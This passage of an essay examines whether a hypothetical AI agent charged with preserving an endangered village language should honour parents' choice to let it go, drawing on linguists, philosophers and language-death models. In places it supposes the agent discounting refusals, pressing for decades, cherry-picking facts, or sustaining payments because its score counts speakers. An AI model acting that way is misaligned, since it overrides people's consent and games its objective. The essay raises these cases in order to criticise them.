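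Mufwene supports this by comparing colonies. Europeans looked down on local languages nearly everywhere they ruled, so contempt alone can't explain why some languages declined and others didn't. In the Americas and Australia, where Europeans settled and eventually drew the local people into their economy, European languages have mostly replaced the local ones. In most of Africa, where colonizers came mainly to extract wealth, ordinary workers didn't need a European language, and the African languages survived. South Africa and Zimbabwe kept their African languages despite their large settler populations, and Mufwene says this is because the settlers refused to let Africans fully into the same economy. The comparison is broad and he admits exceptions, but it fits the village, where the school, the clinic and the jobs all use the national language.

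If Mufwene is right, the film evenings would probably fail even if they were permissible. He says that reviving a language requires conditions hospitable to it, and that encouraging speakers to take more pride in their heritage isn't enough. The agent would have to make the old language useful again, perhaps by paying for a nurse who speaks it or by starting a business that runs in it. These would give the villagers more options. But an agent can also make a language useful by cutting off the alternatives, and it would find from Mufwene's own cases that segregation helps a way of speaking survive. Gullah, a variety spoken by African Americans on the Sea Islands of South Carolina and Georgia, has survived partly because the affluent and mostly white newcomers live apart from its speakers. Ocracoke English is endangered because its white speakers mix with and marry mainlanders.

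This is a good reason not to put continuity ahead of the speakers' welfare. Mufwene also disputes the assumption that any attempt to save a language serves the people associated with it, and he doubts that there are language rights distinct from human rights. Without such rights, nobody could override the parents by claiming to speak for the language itself. But villagers who wanted schooling in their own language would also have to base their claim on general human rights, which they might find less specific than they would like.

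The sociologist Abram de Swaan made a related complaint in a 2004 essay on what he called linguistic sentimentalism. The label suits an outsider who mourns a language she would never bother to learn. It is less fair to a grandmother who wants to joke with her grandchildren in the language she jokes in best, and her wish isn't a poor reason just because it is a sentiment.

Mufwene's account seems to support honoring the choice, but it weakens the idea that there was one. He says that nobody plans to give up their traditions, and that most people in a language shift don't notice it until it is too late to do much. Many intend to be bilingual and then run out of occasions to use the older language. If that is true of the village, the agent can respect the parents' everyday habits, but the parents may never have decided to end the language.

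Calling a shift adaptive also does not show that it was free. People adapt to conditions others impose on them, and Mufwene himself asks why so many remedies act on the victims and so few on the people who created those conditions. The linguist Nancy Dorian, who has studied dominant groups' contempt for minority languages, published a reply to Ladefoged in 1993.

### A textbook case of voluntary shift

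The argument would be stronger with an example of a community that nearly everyone agrees gave up its language voluntarily. In 2010, commenters on Language on the Move's *The ethics of saving endangered languages* briefly debated whether there had ever been one. A reader claimed that people throughout history had given up their languages voluntarily and that nothing had happened. The linguist Peter Austin answered that languages carry people's identity, history and songs, that hundreds of communities had been forced to abandon theirs, and that he would like to see a real example of a voluntary shift. Another linguist, Ingrid Piller, offered the Dutch and German migrants in post-war Australia as "textbook examples of voluntary language shift".

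The migrants are good examples because they had chosen to move to a country where they knew people spoke English, and their languages were secure in the places they came from. If the agent had visited a Dutch family in Melbourne whose children answered in English, it is hard to see what right it would have had to interfere. Speaking German on an Australian street a few years after the war may have been uncomfortable, but a decision can involve some discomfort and still be voluntary, or very few decisions would be.

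The migrants could stop speaking Dutch without ending the language, because millions of people in the Netherlands still spoke it. A grandchild who felt the loss could take a course or spend a year in Utrecht. In the invented village, nobody elsewhere speaks the language. The Australian case shows that people can freely let a language go within their own families, and that outsiders should usually not interfere. It doesn't show that the same freedom settles the matter when the language has no other speakers. That depends on whether the last speakers have a duty that ordinary speakers don't. If they do, the duty falls on them by bad luck, since the villagers did nothing to make their language rare.

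An agent that cared only about autonomy would treat the Dutch family and the village the same way, as long as both had decided freely, but one that cared about continuity would ignore the family and focus on the village.

### Taylor and Habermas on survival

The philosopher Charles Taylor asks what a community may do to keep its own culture going, using Quebec as his example. The province's laws barred French-speaking and immigrant parents from sending their children to English-language schools, required businesses with more than fifty employees to operate in French, and banned commercial signs in any language other than French. Canada's Supreme Court struck down the ban on signs, though it would have accepted a rule that every sign include French. Quebec then used a constitutional clause to keep the ban in force for a limited period.

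To many English-speaking Canadians these laws looked illiberal. Taylor traces their view to a theory he takes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, that a liberal society must not adopt any official view of the good life. It should commit only to treating people fairly, because if it backed the majority's idea of a good life, it would be treating everyone else's as worth less. A government breaks this rule when it declares the survival of French culture to be a good.

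Taylor thinks the laws are meant to ensure that there will be people in the future who want to use French, and so they "actively seek to create members of the community". He therefore thinks it isn't enough to defend them as a way for the state to keep a shared resource, like clean air or green spaces, available to anyone who wants it. For the same reason, he finds Will Kymlicka's defense of minority cultures incomplete. Kymlicka argues that people need an intact culture to form and pursue their own idea of a good life. Taylor replies that this may justify helping people alive now, but not measures to secure a culture through indefinite future generations, which is what French Canadians mean by *la survivance*.

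Taylor's alternative is a liberalism that lets a society have strong collective aims, provided that it respects those who don't share them and protects fundamental rights such as life, liberty, due process, free speech and free practice of religion. The society may restrict lesser freedoms, such as the choice of language on a shop sign, if it has a strong enough reason. This is close to having the village's agent pursue continuity with a limit on means, except that a list of rights sets the limit, and a parent's refusal doesn't add to that list. Taylor could accept a compulsory school if the villagers voted for it themselves, even though an outside agent may not impose one.

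Habermas doesn't object to helping minority cultures, but he rejects the aim of guaranteeing their survival. Equal rights, he says, can lead to self-administration, subsidies and other support, and endangered indigenous cultures have special claims because of how the majority took over their countries. But this protection is for the sake of the members. A culture continues by convincing the people who grow up in it that it is worth carrying on, and the state can make that possible but can't guarantee it. A guarantee would take away the members' freedom to say yes or no, which they need to make the heritage their own. This is why he thinks we can't conserve cultures as we conserve species, which don't depend on persuading their members to continue.

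His objection is partly moral and partly practical. He argues that we couldn't preserve cultures the way we preserve species even if we wanted to, because cultures stay alive through criticism, borrowing and sometimes a break with their own traditions. A culture that nobody could leave or alter would therefore lose its vitality. This prediction is doubtful, since some strict communities have lasted a long time, though Habermas insists that even the Amish depend on leaving later generations free to go. His moral objection doesn't depend on the prediction.

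K. Anthony Appiah, in the same volume, agrees with Taylor that a society may have collective aims but doubts that indefinite survival can be one of them. He observes that people who want French Canadian culture to survive want their own descendants to carry it on, and would not be satisfied if unrelated people were paid to practice it on an island in the South Pacific. An agent told only to keep a practice in use might well consider that arrangement. Appiah argues that an aim about descendants resembles the wish of parents who arrange a marriage their daughter doesn't want. If her autonomy counts against their wish, the autonomy of a whole generation should count against the wishes of the generation before it.

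Taylor doesn't say what makes cultural survival a legitimate aim. He doesn't need to in the case of Quebec, because most Quebeckers wanted their culture to last. If the aim is legitimate because the members hold it, the agent has nothing to defend in a village that has stopped caring whether its culture survives. If it is legitimate because the integrity of cultures is part of a good life, as some of his remarks suggest, the agent might still have reason to defend the village's culture. Taylor also doesn't say how a francophone parent who prefers an English school should regard a law made in the name of her own community's survival.

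Habermas's argument has a different gap. He wants every citizen to have the chance to grow up within a cultural heritage and then to continue it, change it or leave it. But a child can't give up a language she never learned, and parents who speak only the national language to her have made that choice for her before she can talk. The freedom Habermas protects seems to require that someone teach her the language first. Appiah sees that teaching also shapes the child's choice. Children don't begin with values of their own, so adults have to give them some, and adults who teach a tradition well are partly making the people who will later endorse it. The child therefore wouldn't be deciding for herself from the start, whether her parents withheld the language or the agent taught it to her.

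## Pressure and free choice

The argument for honoring the choice applies only to free choices, so anyone who relies on it needs a way to tell whether a choice was free. The parents in the invented village say they are content, but people under pressure often say the same. In an interview quoted by The Society Pages, the linguist K. David Harrison said that abandoning a language is "not usually a free decision", because politics, markets, schools and the contempt of larger groups often coerce people into it. Some of this is coercion in the ordinary sense, but if market forces also count, hardly anyone chooses a language or a job freely.

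A more useful approach is to look for particular defects in the choice. Someone may have forced it. Keeping the practice may bring penalties or contempt. The people choosing may believe something false, or they may have stopped wanting what they couldn't have. These defects often occur together, but an agent would need different evidence to detect each one.

### Force

Canada's residential schools were a case of forced assimilation, which cannot be taken for consent. The authorities took Aboriginal children from their families, "forcibly if necessary" in the words of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission of Canada's *Honouring the Truth, Reconciling for the Future* (2015), and placed them in the schools for much of their childhood. The report summarizes an official inquiry that spent six years hearing from former pupils across the country. Marie Wilson, one of the commissioners, said that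 the children suffered severe punishment for speaking their family's language, according to Common Dreams' *Canadian government charged cultural genocide over indigenous schools* (2015). Duncan Campbell Scott, whom PressProgress's *14 first-hand stories underlining how residential schools tried to "get rid" of Indigenous cultures* calls the architect of the program, wanted to continue until every Indian in Canada had been "absorbed into the body politic".

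Force is harder to recognize a generation later. Suppose the village's parents went to a school where teachers hit them for using the old language, and the government closed the school twenty years ago. Nobody threatens them today, but they speak the national language to their babies, perhaps because they still feel uneasy using the old one in front of a child. An agent that checked only for present threats would call this a free choice. *The legacy*, the part of the Canadian commission's report on the lasting effects of residential schools, includes the critically endangered state of most Aboriginal languages among those effects.

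After a violent history, the absence of a law against the old language is very little evidence for the agent that today's choice is free. The choice may still be free, since some former pupils will have come to prefer the national language for other reasons.

### Penalties and stigma

Parents can also give up a language when nobody forces them to. In *Language loss and linguistic suicide*, Beck and Lam describe the speakers of Upper Necaxa Totonac, a language of some 3,000 people in three villages in the Mexican state of Puebla. In 2003, most parents there spoke Spanish to their young children, although they had learned it late and were more comfortable in Totonac. Many of them still used Totonac with friends and in trade. Beck and Lam call this "linguistic suicide", meaning that parents decide not to pass on their language, without overt coercion.

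Totonac speakers faced plenty of contempt, though. People in the villages believe that the Mexican insult *naco*, roughly "simpleton", comes from *totonaco*. Mexicans commonly call indigenous languages dialects because they think these languages have no grammar. A 54-year-old man told the researchers that many people were ashamed to speak Totonac because of the sophisticated people in the village. Many fluent speakers deny knowing it when asked, and some parents remembered teachers scolding them at school for not speaking Spanish.

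Nancy Dorian considers contempt of this kind a common cause of language loss. In *Western language ideologies and small-language prospects* (2012), she writes that languages are "seldom admired to death but are frequently despised to death". She had also argued with Ladefoged in a 1993 reply to his view that linguists should not talk speakers out of giving up a language. Turin and Kruijt (2017) credit the reply with presenting language endangerment as an issue that deserves sustained academic attention. Its best-known point is that any dealing with a threatened language is a political act, even recording it for posterity.

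If Dorian is right, an outsider can't become neutral by standing back. A linguist who accepts the speakers' answer and leaves does nothing about the contempt. This weakens the suggestion that Ladefoged was merely being modest, but it doesn't refute him. He could agree that his restraint has political effects and still think persuasion is worse.

Evidence from the Totonac villages also supports Mufwene, who puts the economy ahead of pride. Families there had switched from growing food to growing coffee for cash. When the price of coffee fell in the 1990s, many people lost their land or couldn't pay their debts, and men left for Mexico City and the United States. About 500 people from Chicontla, a village of nearly 5,000, were working in the United States. A 46-year-old man from the neighboring village of Patla said that young people needed Spanish to get by in places where nobody speaks Totonac.

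This explains why parents wanted their children to learn Spanish, but not why they stopped speaking Totonac to them. Children can learn two languages, and some in Patla were still learning Totonac from their grandparents while their parents spoke Spanish. The parents must have had another reason to drop Totonac. One possible reason is shame, and another is a mistaken belief about how children learn.

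### False beliefs

Many Totonac parents feared that learning Totonac would confuse their children and keep them from becoming fluent in Spanish. A 36-year-old mother of three had learned Spanish as an adult and did not want her children to go through the same thing. She spoke Spanish to them from birth, sometimes scolded the older two for answering in Totonac, and was happy when the youngest said his first words in Spanish. Beck and Lam cite Susan Garzon's similar finding in the Mayan community of Mazapa. Parents there believed that the local language would make it harder to learn Spanish and do well at school, and Garzon thought that such beliefs mattered more than government policy or the ban on the language in schools.

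Research on bilingual teaching gives reason to doubt the belief that two languages confuse children. Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021), in *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, summarize studies in which pupils learned part or all of the curriculum in their first language. These pupils typically did better at school overall and were no worse at the dominant language. The studies covered classrooms, not homes, but any serious confusion should have shown up in the pupils' results.

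The parents were also right that school is harder for children who don't speak the language it teaches in. An article in The Conversation on the costs of promoting minority languages describes children in Wales who speak no Welsh at home and go to schools that teach in Welsh. They often struggle, and their grades can suffer. A child who spoke only Totonac would be in much the same position in a school that taught in Spanish. The mother from Patla therefore had good reason to want her children to know Spanish before they started school. She was mistaken only if she thought they had to give up Totonac to learn it.

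A mistake like this is the easiest defect for an outsider to correct without pressuring anyone. Davis quotes the linguist David Crystal, who argued in *Language Death* (2000) that outsiders should affirm a community's right to decide for itself and also help it make an informed decision. Crystal saw no essential difference between teaching people about water management and teaching them about language. He thought total non-intervention would be "a blatant disregard of history". He admitted that the effort may be hopeless where a community believes that every outsider wants to dominate it.

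The comparison with water fits a claim such as "two languages confuse a baby", which evidence can disprove. But Crystal also wanted to change strongly negative views of a language, and those are partly judgments of worth. A parent who knows all the facts and still finds the old language useless hasn't made a factual mistake. Ladefoged would let an outsider present the facts, so he and Crystal disagree mostly about what should happen after that.

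An outsider can also turn information into a campaign by choosing which facts to share. An agent could tell the village's parents about the low suicide rates in Indigenous communities of British Columbia where many people speak the native language. It should then add that, according to The Conversation, the Canadian researcher Chris Lalonde and his colleagues later found that promoting language and culture alone had no influence on suicide rates, and that communities also needed schooling, jobs and family support. A good way to check the agent's honesty is to see whether it volunteers facts that count against continuing.

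*On Language Endangerment, once more* (2015), a post by linguists on the blog Humans Who Read Grammars, draws a somewhat different line, allowing researchers to "insist" by asking, recording and making teaching materials, but never to take away the community's agency or claim to know better what it should do. A human researcher can insist only until her grant runs out and she goes home, whereas an AI agent could keep asking for decades.

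### Adaptive preferences

A person can know all the facts, face no threat, and still want something only because she has given up on anything better. Such a wish, formed by adjusting to a lack of good options, is called an adaptive preference. The philosopher Jon Elster made the idea prominent in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In Elster's account, the person doesn't notice her preferences changing, unlike someone who deliberately tries to be satisfied with less.

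Elster also distinguishes adaptation from learning. Someone who moves from a farm to a city and comes to prefer the city may have learned something about city life. If so, she should still prefer the city after moving back. If she goes back to preferring the farm, she was only adjusting to wherever she lived. The equivalent for the village would be a change of circumstances, such as a clinic that welcomes the old language. If parents then started using the language again, they had probably been adapting when they gave it up.

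Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They seem to have felt no anger about this until a government program encouraged them to see it as wrong. Nussbaum concludes that people's satisfaction is a poor measure of how well off they are. She instead uses a list of capabilities, which are the things a person needs to be able to do or be to live with dignity, such as being healthy and planning one's own life.

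In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader defines an adaptive preference roughly as one that conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, that the person formed in bad conditions, and that the person would probably change in better ones. Khader denies that people with such preferences lack autonomy in general. She argues that many are sensibly giving up one good thing for another because they can't have both, and that they still value what they gave up. She wants development workers to deliberate with the people concerned to find out whether they are making such a trade.

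Language shift fits these theories only in part. Dirty water makes people ill whether or not they mind it, but a villager who doesn't mind losing a language may lose nothing she needs, as long as her family can still talk to one another. Nussbaum's list includes no particular language. To call the villager's wish to give up her language adaptive by Khader's definition, we would have to show not only that she formed it in poverty but also that losing the language harms her.

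A possible real case comes from Plougastel-Daoulas in Brittany, where Mari Jones studied Breton speakers in the 1990s. According to Beck and Lam's summary, over 80 percent of Breton-speaking parents spoke mainly Breton to older relatives, but only 20 percent spoke it to their children, although no policy prohibited Breton at home. The people who used Breton most were the least supportive of teaching it at school. They may have absorbed the view that their own speech was worthless. They may instead have objected to the standard Breton taught at school because they barely recognized it. Davis quotes Suzanne Romaine on how far standard Breton differs from the traditional speech of older working-class people.

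The Totonac speakers whom Beck and Lam quote look more like Khader's traders than Elster's fox. The 54-year-old man told the researchers many times that he was proud to speak Totonac, though his daughters know none of it and his son only a little. Parents called the language part of their heritage and said it would be a shame to lose it.

### Roads, schools and what they can show

An agent that couldn't interview everyone might hope to infer pressure from statistics. Bromham and colleagues did the kind of analysis it would want. They rated the endangerment of 6,511 languages, over 90 percent of those spoken today, on a seven-level scale based on where people use each language and whether children learn it. They then looked for the best predictors of endangerment among 51 variables, including population, schooling, laws, income, climate and roads.

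Related or nearby languages share much of their history, so the model did not treat them as independent cases. The researchers chose predictors using one part of the data, checked the fit on the rest, and then estimated the final model on all of it. The final model explains 34 percent of the variation in language endangerment, which the researchers say is comparable to the results of similar work on animal and plant species.

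Having few first-language speakers was the strongest predictor of endangerment. Languages were also more endangered where people had more years of schooling, where roads were denser, and where more of the languages nearby were endangered. But languages that bordered or overlapped with many others were less endangered on average, perhaps because people in such places often speak several languages without giving up their first. The model predicts that, without intervention, the rate of loss will at least triple within 40 years and at least 1,500 languages will fall out of use by the end of the century.

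The finding about contact counts against the idea that learning a second language causes people to lose the first. The findings about roads and schooling are harder to interpret. Suppose two countries each have 100 small languages, and in each country 40 become endangered after the government builds schools. In one country, teachers beat pupils who use their own language. In the other, pupils make friends from elsewhere, move to the coast and lose interest in the old language. Both countries would have the same figures in the dataset, because years of schooling measures how long children attend, not how teachers treat them.

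Roads are just as ambiguous, because they take villagers to jobs and markets but also bring in officials, traders and settlers. Bromham and colleagues suggest that movement in both directions may matter. They found no link between language loss and national income or life expectancy, so the effect of roads isn't simply that people drop their languages as they get richer. This still doesn't tell us whether the villagers who travel out want to go.

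Bromham and colleagues also could not measure much of the worst pressure, including past massacres, punishment for speaking a language, and the separation of children from their parents. Their figures on schooling are national averages, which hide differences between the capital and a remote valley. Laws are also a poor guide to pressure. Policies in favor of minority education were not associated with lower language endangerment worldwide, perhaps because they vary so much in practice. The United States' Bilingual Education Act of 1968, for example, mainly used children's first languages as a bridge to English.

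An agent could use data on roads and schooling to decide which villages to visit first, but to learn whether the villagers wanted to give up their language, it would have to find out how they came to give it up.

### A test for pressure

Given these defects, the agent could ask in each place whether the bearers would still give up the practice if they could keep it without losing income, safety or respect. This proposed test draws on the work above, but no linguist or philosopher cited here states it in this form. It needs some care, because practices also take time and effort. Davis points out that an hour a child spends studying a legacy language is an hour not spent on something else. If the test also assumed that practices took no time or effort, almost everyone would choose to keep almost all of them.

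Let *v* be what continuing the practice is worth to a bearer for its own sake, *h* the effort it takes, and *c* the costs that other people attach to it in income, safety or respect. Letting the practice go is worth 0. She lets it go when

*v* − *h* − *c* < 0,

and she would still let it go without the pressure when

*v* − *h* < 0.

A speaker's choice to give up her language fails the test if she would have kept it without the pressure. If the language is worth 5 to her, and she subtracts 2 for the effort of keeping it and 4 for the contempt she faces, the total is −1 and she gives it up. Without the contempt, the total would be 3 and she would keep it, so her choice fails. If the language is worth only 1 to her neighbor, who faces the same effort and contempt, the total is −5 with the contempt and −1 without it. The neighbor's choice passes because she would give up the language either way,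 even though people have treated her just as badly.

Removing one pressure at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose contempt and lost wages each subtract 4 from the first woman's total for speaking the old language. If the agent imagines removing only one of them, the total is still negative, at −1. Each pressure then looks harmless, although she would keep the language if both disappeared.

Force is an extreme value of *c*. A false belief makes *c* look larger than it is, as when a parent counts damage to her child's Spanish that won't happen. The test therefore has to assume that the bearers know the relevant facts. Adaptation is harder to handle because it changes *v*. If years of contempt have reduced the language's worth to the first woman from 5 to 1, removing the contempt leaves a total of −1, and her choice passes the test when it shouldn't. The agent would have to ask what she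 would want after living for some years without the contempt. Nobody knows how many years that should be, and the longer the period, the more the answer reflects her new life rather than her present wishes.

When the villagers' choice fails the test, they have not validly consented to the end of their language, but it doesn't follow that they have consented to the agent's lessons. If the parents have refused the lessons, the refusal still stands, because a person needs no good reason to turn a stranger away. This matters especially for an agent that treats consent as evidence, since it can discount a refusal if it believes the parents were pressured. The agent should use the test to find out what is wrong with the villagers' options, not to treat a refusal as consent.

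### The village and the Totonac parents

The first description of the village omits the most important information, the parents' reason for speaking only the national language to their children when they could use both. The table shows how the result depends on that reason.

| Why parents stopped using the old language with children | Would they keep it without the costs? | Result |
|---|---|---|
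| Teachers once hit them for speaking it | Probably, once they felt safe | Fails |
| Clinic staff mock anyone with the accent | Probably | Fails |
| They think two languages confuse a baby | Probably, once they knew better | Fails |
| They have come to find it ugly after years of insults | Perhaps, after some time | Unclear |
| They like the national language better and can't be bothered with two | No | Passes |

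Parents in every row could truthfully say they were content, so the agent would have to ask something more specific, such as what they expect to happen to a child who speaks the old language in town. It could also look at families who would lose little by keeping the language. If the owner of the only shop has a secure income and everyone's respect but still doesn't speak the old language to her children, the pressure on her neighbors may matter less than it seems. But one family is weak evidence, and her choice may depend on what everyone else is doing.

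Most of the Totonac parents would probably fail the test. They say they wanted their children to speak Spanish, get work and not feel ashamed. The children could have had all of this and spoken Totonac too if other people had not held the language in contempt. A 50-year-old mother of eight from Patla comes close to saying this herself. She had disliked speaking Totonac to her children and wanted them to learn Spanish. By 2003 their Spanish was secure, so Totonac no longer threatened it, and she wished they knew Totonac and felt she had done "a bad thing" by not teaching them.

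Her regret isn't proof, because people judge past decisions differently once they have had the benefits, and she might have been equally unhappy if her children had spoken Totonac and failed at school. Beck and Lam quote only a few speakers, who may be unusually reflective. The mother who was pleased by her youngest child's first Spanish words expresses no regret in the passages they quote. Some families may have given up Totonac because they never cared for it, and their choice would count as free.

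These parents' decision is hard to classify as either forced or free. They deliberately chose how to speak in their own homes, and Beck and Lam insist that they were willful agents. But many of them would probably have chosen differently if their neighbors and their children's teachers had respected the language.

### Objections to the test

The test rejects wishes that depend on penalties other people attach to the alternative. It doesn't reject a wish merely for having a cause, since every wish has one. A girl who prefers the national language because her favorite singer uses it didn't choose to like the singer, but the singer doesn't penalize her for speaking another language. The test is harder to apply when a language lacks prestige. Beck and Lam quote the linguist Norman Denison, who wrote in 1977 that children lose interest in a language without connotations of youth, modernity and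 success. Such a language may merely seem dull, or people may look down on anyone who speaks it. Only the second involves a penalty, the loss of respect, but a teenager may not notice the difference.

A more practical worry is that the test may describe a world nobody can offer. No one can make a language with 400 speakers as useful for finding work as one with 40 million, but the village's children can learn the national language and keep the old one, so keeping it need not cost them any income. Some practices do conflict with earning a living. If the harvest rite takes three weeks and every employer in town dismisses people who are absent that long, the villagers can't keep both the rite and their jobs, and the agent may be unable to change the employers' minds.

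Choices without good alternatives can also be valid. A patient whose leg is infected may have to choose between amputation and death, and we still accept her consent to the operation. The surgeon may rely on her consent because he didn't cause the infection. Someone who had infected her on purpose couldn't use that consent to prove he had done her no wrong. Similarly, an agent that had nothing to do with the village's poverty may respect the parents' decision as the best one open to them, but a government that had punished children for speaking the language couldn't cite that decision to show that nobody had lost anything.

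The test may also insult the people it is meant to protect. The Totonac mother worked hard in her weaker language to spare her children a difficulty she knew well, and she would be right to dismiss a visitor who told her that this wasn't really her choice. Mufwene complains in *Language Endangerment* that the literature contains very little about what the affected people gain and lose by adapting. Mufwene also wonders, in a post to a linguists' mailing list, whether linguists can think of speakers as human beings who need to survive, and not just as sources of information.

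Part of the answer is to be clear about who is at fault. Calling a choice pressured criticizes whoever made the alternative difficult, and the parents may still have chosen well. For a similar reason, Khader refuses to treat such people as lacking autonomy. But the distinction is easier to make in writing than in conversation with a family, and an agent that told the parents their choice was pressured could offend them even if it was right. It has little reason to tell them. If the clinic mocks people for their accent, the agent can raise that with the clinic.

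Finally, people can be under pressure to keep a practice as well as to give it up. The test has to apply to both choices, or it will treat every abandonment as suspect and assume that every surviving practice was kept freely. If other people impose a penalty *d* for giving the practice up, a bearer keeps it when *v* − *h* + *d* is above 0, but her choice passes the test only if *v* − *h* is also above 0. Someone for whom the language is worth 1 and takes 2 in effort would keep it if the penalty for giving it up were 4, but not without it. Where neighbors punish keeping the practice and relatives punish giving it up, the agent would have to imagine both pressures removed at once.

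Wales and Quebec provide real examples of this pressure. According to The Conversation, about 538,300 people in Wales speak Welsh fluently, and the government wants a million speakers by 2050. The plan requires children from families that don't speak Welsh to attend Welsh-medium schools. Many parents choose these schools gladly, but in some places there is no other option. In Quebec, a 2022 law known as Bill 96 requires civil servants to speak and write only in French when acting officially, with certain exceptions. Parents who use the only school within reach, or clerks who write in French to keep their jobs, haven't thereby endorsed the language.

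Such policies may still be justified. Wales is trying to reverse centuries of denigration and decline, and pupils who leave school proficient in Welsh later earn more on average within Wales than those who speak only English. But this higher income attracts people to Welsh much as wages in Mexico City attract people to Spanish, so we can't call one pressure and the other opportunity just because we prefer the result.

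An agent with a preservation objective would have to apply the same standard to its own work. If it paid the village's parents for each sentence they spoke to a child in the old language, they would lose income if they stopped. The language might then survive for another generation without anyone having freely chosen to keep it. The agent could end the payments to find out whether parents would still choose to speak it, but if its score depended on the number of speakers, it would have a strong reason not to.

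## Individual choices and collective outcomes

The test for pressure applies to one person's choice at a time. Every family in the invented village could pass it, even if nearly all of them would prefer a village where the children spoke the old language. A language is of little use to a child who has nobody to speak it with, so each family's best choice depends on what the others do.

### A game about teaching

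Suppose 50 families in the village have young children, and each decides whether to teach them the old language. Teaching pays a family

10*p* − 6,

where *p* is the share of families who teach. The 10 is what the language is worth to a family if every other child speaks it too, and the 6 is the effort of raising a child in two languages. Not teaching pays 0. Nobody punishes, mocks or misleads anyone.

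If every family teaches, each gets 4. A family that stopped would get 0, so none wants to stop. If no family teaches, each gets 0, and a family that started alone would get 0.2 − 6, or −5.8, so none wants to start. Both situations are stable, although every family is better off in the first. The tipping point is 30 families, or 60 percent, where 10*p* − 6 = 0. If 35 families teach, each of them gets 1, and the other 15 would gain by joining. If 25 teach, each of them loses 1 and has reason to stop.

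A temporary shock can therefore end the language permanently. Suppose all 50 families teach it until 21 of them leave to work in town for a few years. They switch to the national language there and still speak it to their children after they return. Only 29 families now teach the old language, so *p* is 0.58 and the net benefit of teaching is −0.2. Those 29 begin to give up as well, and each one that does makes teaching less worthwhile for the rest. An agent that arrived ten years later and looked for penalties would find none.

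The AI would hear two honest answers that seem to conflict. A mother would say no if it asked whether she wanted to teach her son the old language, because he would have nobody to speak it with. But she would say yes if it asked whether she would like all the village's children to speak it. The parents' contentment might reflect only their answer to the first question.

The game depends on families wanting roughly the same thing. If the effort were 12 instead of 6, the net benefit of teaching would be −2 even if every family taught, and the families would be right to let the language go. A grandmother who valued the old songs enough would teach them regardless of what her neighbors did.

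### The Abrams and Strogatz model

A well-known mathematical model has a similar tipping point. Abrams and Strogatz (2003), in *Modelling the dynamics of language death*, imagined two languages, X and Y, competing for speakers. A language becomes more attractive as more people speak it and as its status rises. Status means the social or economic opportunities that the language gives its speakers, and contempt for them would presumably lower it. If *x* is the share of people who speak X, and *s* is its status on a scale from 0 to 1, then *x* changes over time at the rate

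d*x*/d*t* = (1 − *x*)*cxᵃs* − *xc*(1 − *x*)*ᵃ*(1 − *s*).

The first term is the flow of people from Y to X, which is the share who speak Y times the rate at which each of them switches. The second term is the flow the other way. The constant *c* sets the speed of switching, and the exponent *a* sets how strongly switching depends on each language's share of speakers. If *a* is above 1, a language with few speakers attracts disproportionately few new ones.

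The threshold is the value of *x* at which the flows are equal. Setting the terms equal and dividing both by *cx*(1 − *x*) gives

*xᵃ*⁻¹*s* = (1 − *x*)*ᵃ*⁻¹(1 − *s*),

and rearranging gives

*x*/(1 − *x*) = ((1 − *s*)/*s*)^(1/(*a* − 1)).

If *a* is above 1, a language above this share grows until everyone speaks it, and a language below it declines until no one does. Abrams and Strogatz fitted the model to data from 42 regions of Peru, Bolivia, Scotland, Wales, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine. To their surprise, *a* was roughly the same everywhere, with a mean of 1.31 and a standard deviation of 0.25. At *a* = 1.31 and *s* = 0.4, a language declines unless more than about 79 percent of people speak it. At *s* = 0.55 the threshold is about 34 percent, so this increase in status would be enough to make a declining language spoken by half the population grow.

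These percentages are less certain than they look because 1/(*a* − 1) becomes very large as *a* approaches 1. The table gives the threshold at the mean of *a* and at one standard deviation on either side.

| Status of the language | Threshold if *a* = 1.06 | Threshold if *a* = 1.31 | Threshold if *a* = 1.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Over 99% | 79% | 67% |
| 0.46 | 94% | 63% | 57% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
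| 0.55 | 3% | 34% | 41% |

In every column, a language with lower status needs more speakers to survive. But an agent that told a village its language was safe at 80 percent would be claiming far more than the model can support.

The data are also rough. Abrams and Strogatz used several censuses where they could, but for some places they had only the ages of speakers in one recent census, which they acknowledge introduces errors. They reconstructed part of the history of Quechua in Peru from the share of Catholic masses that priests offered in it. They also estimated four quantities for each curve (*c*, *s*, *a* and the starting share), so a smooth decline isn't hard to match.

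The equation also contains no preferences, so it would look the same whether people switched gladly or with regret. It shows that a language can disappear through many separate switches without anyone intending that result. Showing that people would have preferred a different result requires something like the payoffs in the village game.

Abrams and Strogatz were more hopeful about policy than you would expect from their equation. They pointed to Quebec, where laws, education and advertising slowed the decline of French by raising its status. When they extended the model so that a policy could keep adjusting *s*, the two languages could coexist.

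### Adding people who speak both

The original model assumes that everyone speaks only one language, that anyone may meet anyone else, and that the languages never change. The first assumption fails in the village, where every adult speaks two languages. Abrams and Strogatz knew that bilingual societies exist, but they thought most had consisted of separate groups, each with its own language, that had only recently begun to mix. *Modeling the life and death of competing languages* (2017), a review of the field, describes how other researchers soon asked what difference geography and bilingualism would make.

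Galicia, in northwest Spain, is hard to fit into the original model because most people there speak both Galician and Spanish. In *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics*, Mira and Paredes added a bilingual group and a number *k* for how similar the two languages are, from 0 (speakers of one can't converse with speakers of the other) to 1 (the two are the same language). They fitted the Galician data with *k* at 0.80 and a status for Galician of only 0.26. In the original model, a language with that status would need about 97 percent of the population to survive. Similarity matters because people can more easily learn a language that resembles their own, and then they needn't give up their first one.

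However, bilingual speakers don't always save the weaker language. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) describes a version of the model with bilinguals that predicts the same extinction as the original unless someone intervenes once the number of speakers falls below a threshold. *Capturing the diversity of multilingual societies* (2021) reports that an earlier model with bilinguals allowed the languages to coexist only if *a* was below 1, and under fewer conditions than the model without them. Its own model adds which language bilinguals prefer to use and how easy the other language is to learn.

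Weaker languages fare better in more recent work. *Bilingualism beyond a transitional state and its societal stability* (2023) gives bilingual people a status separate from that of either language. For all the valid parameter values it considers, the weaker language can survive, either among people who speak nothing else or within the bilingual group. Where people live can also matter. *Hierarchy of Scales in Language Dynamics* (2015) finds that a language with lower status overall can survive beside a stronger one if it can withstand a small influx of the other's speakers.

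The versions with bilingual speakers are the relevant ones for the village, but they give different results on whether the old language would survive. They suggest that an agent could try to make speaking both languages more useful than speaking one, and need not compete with the national language.

### Gapun

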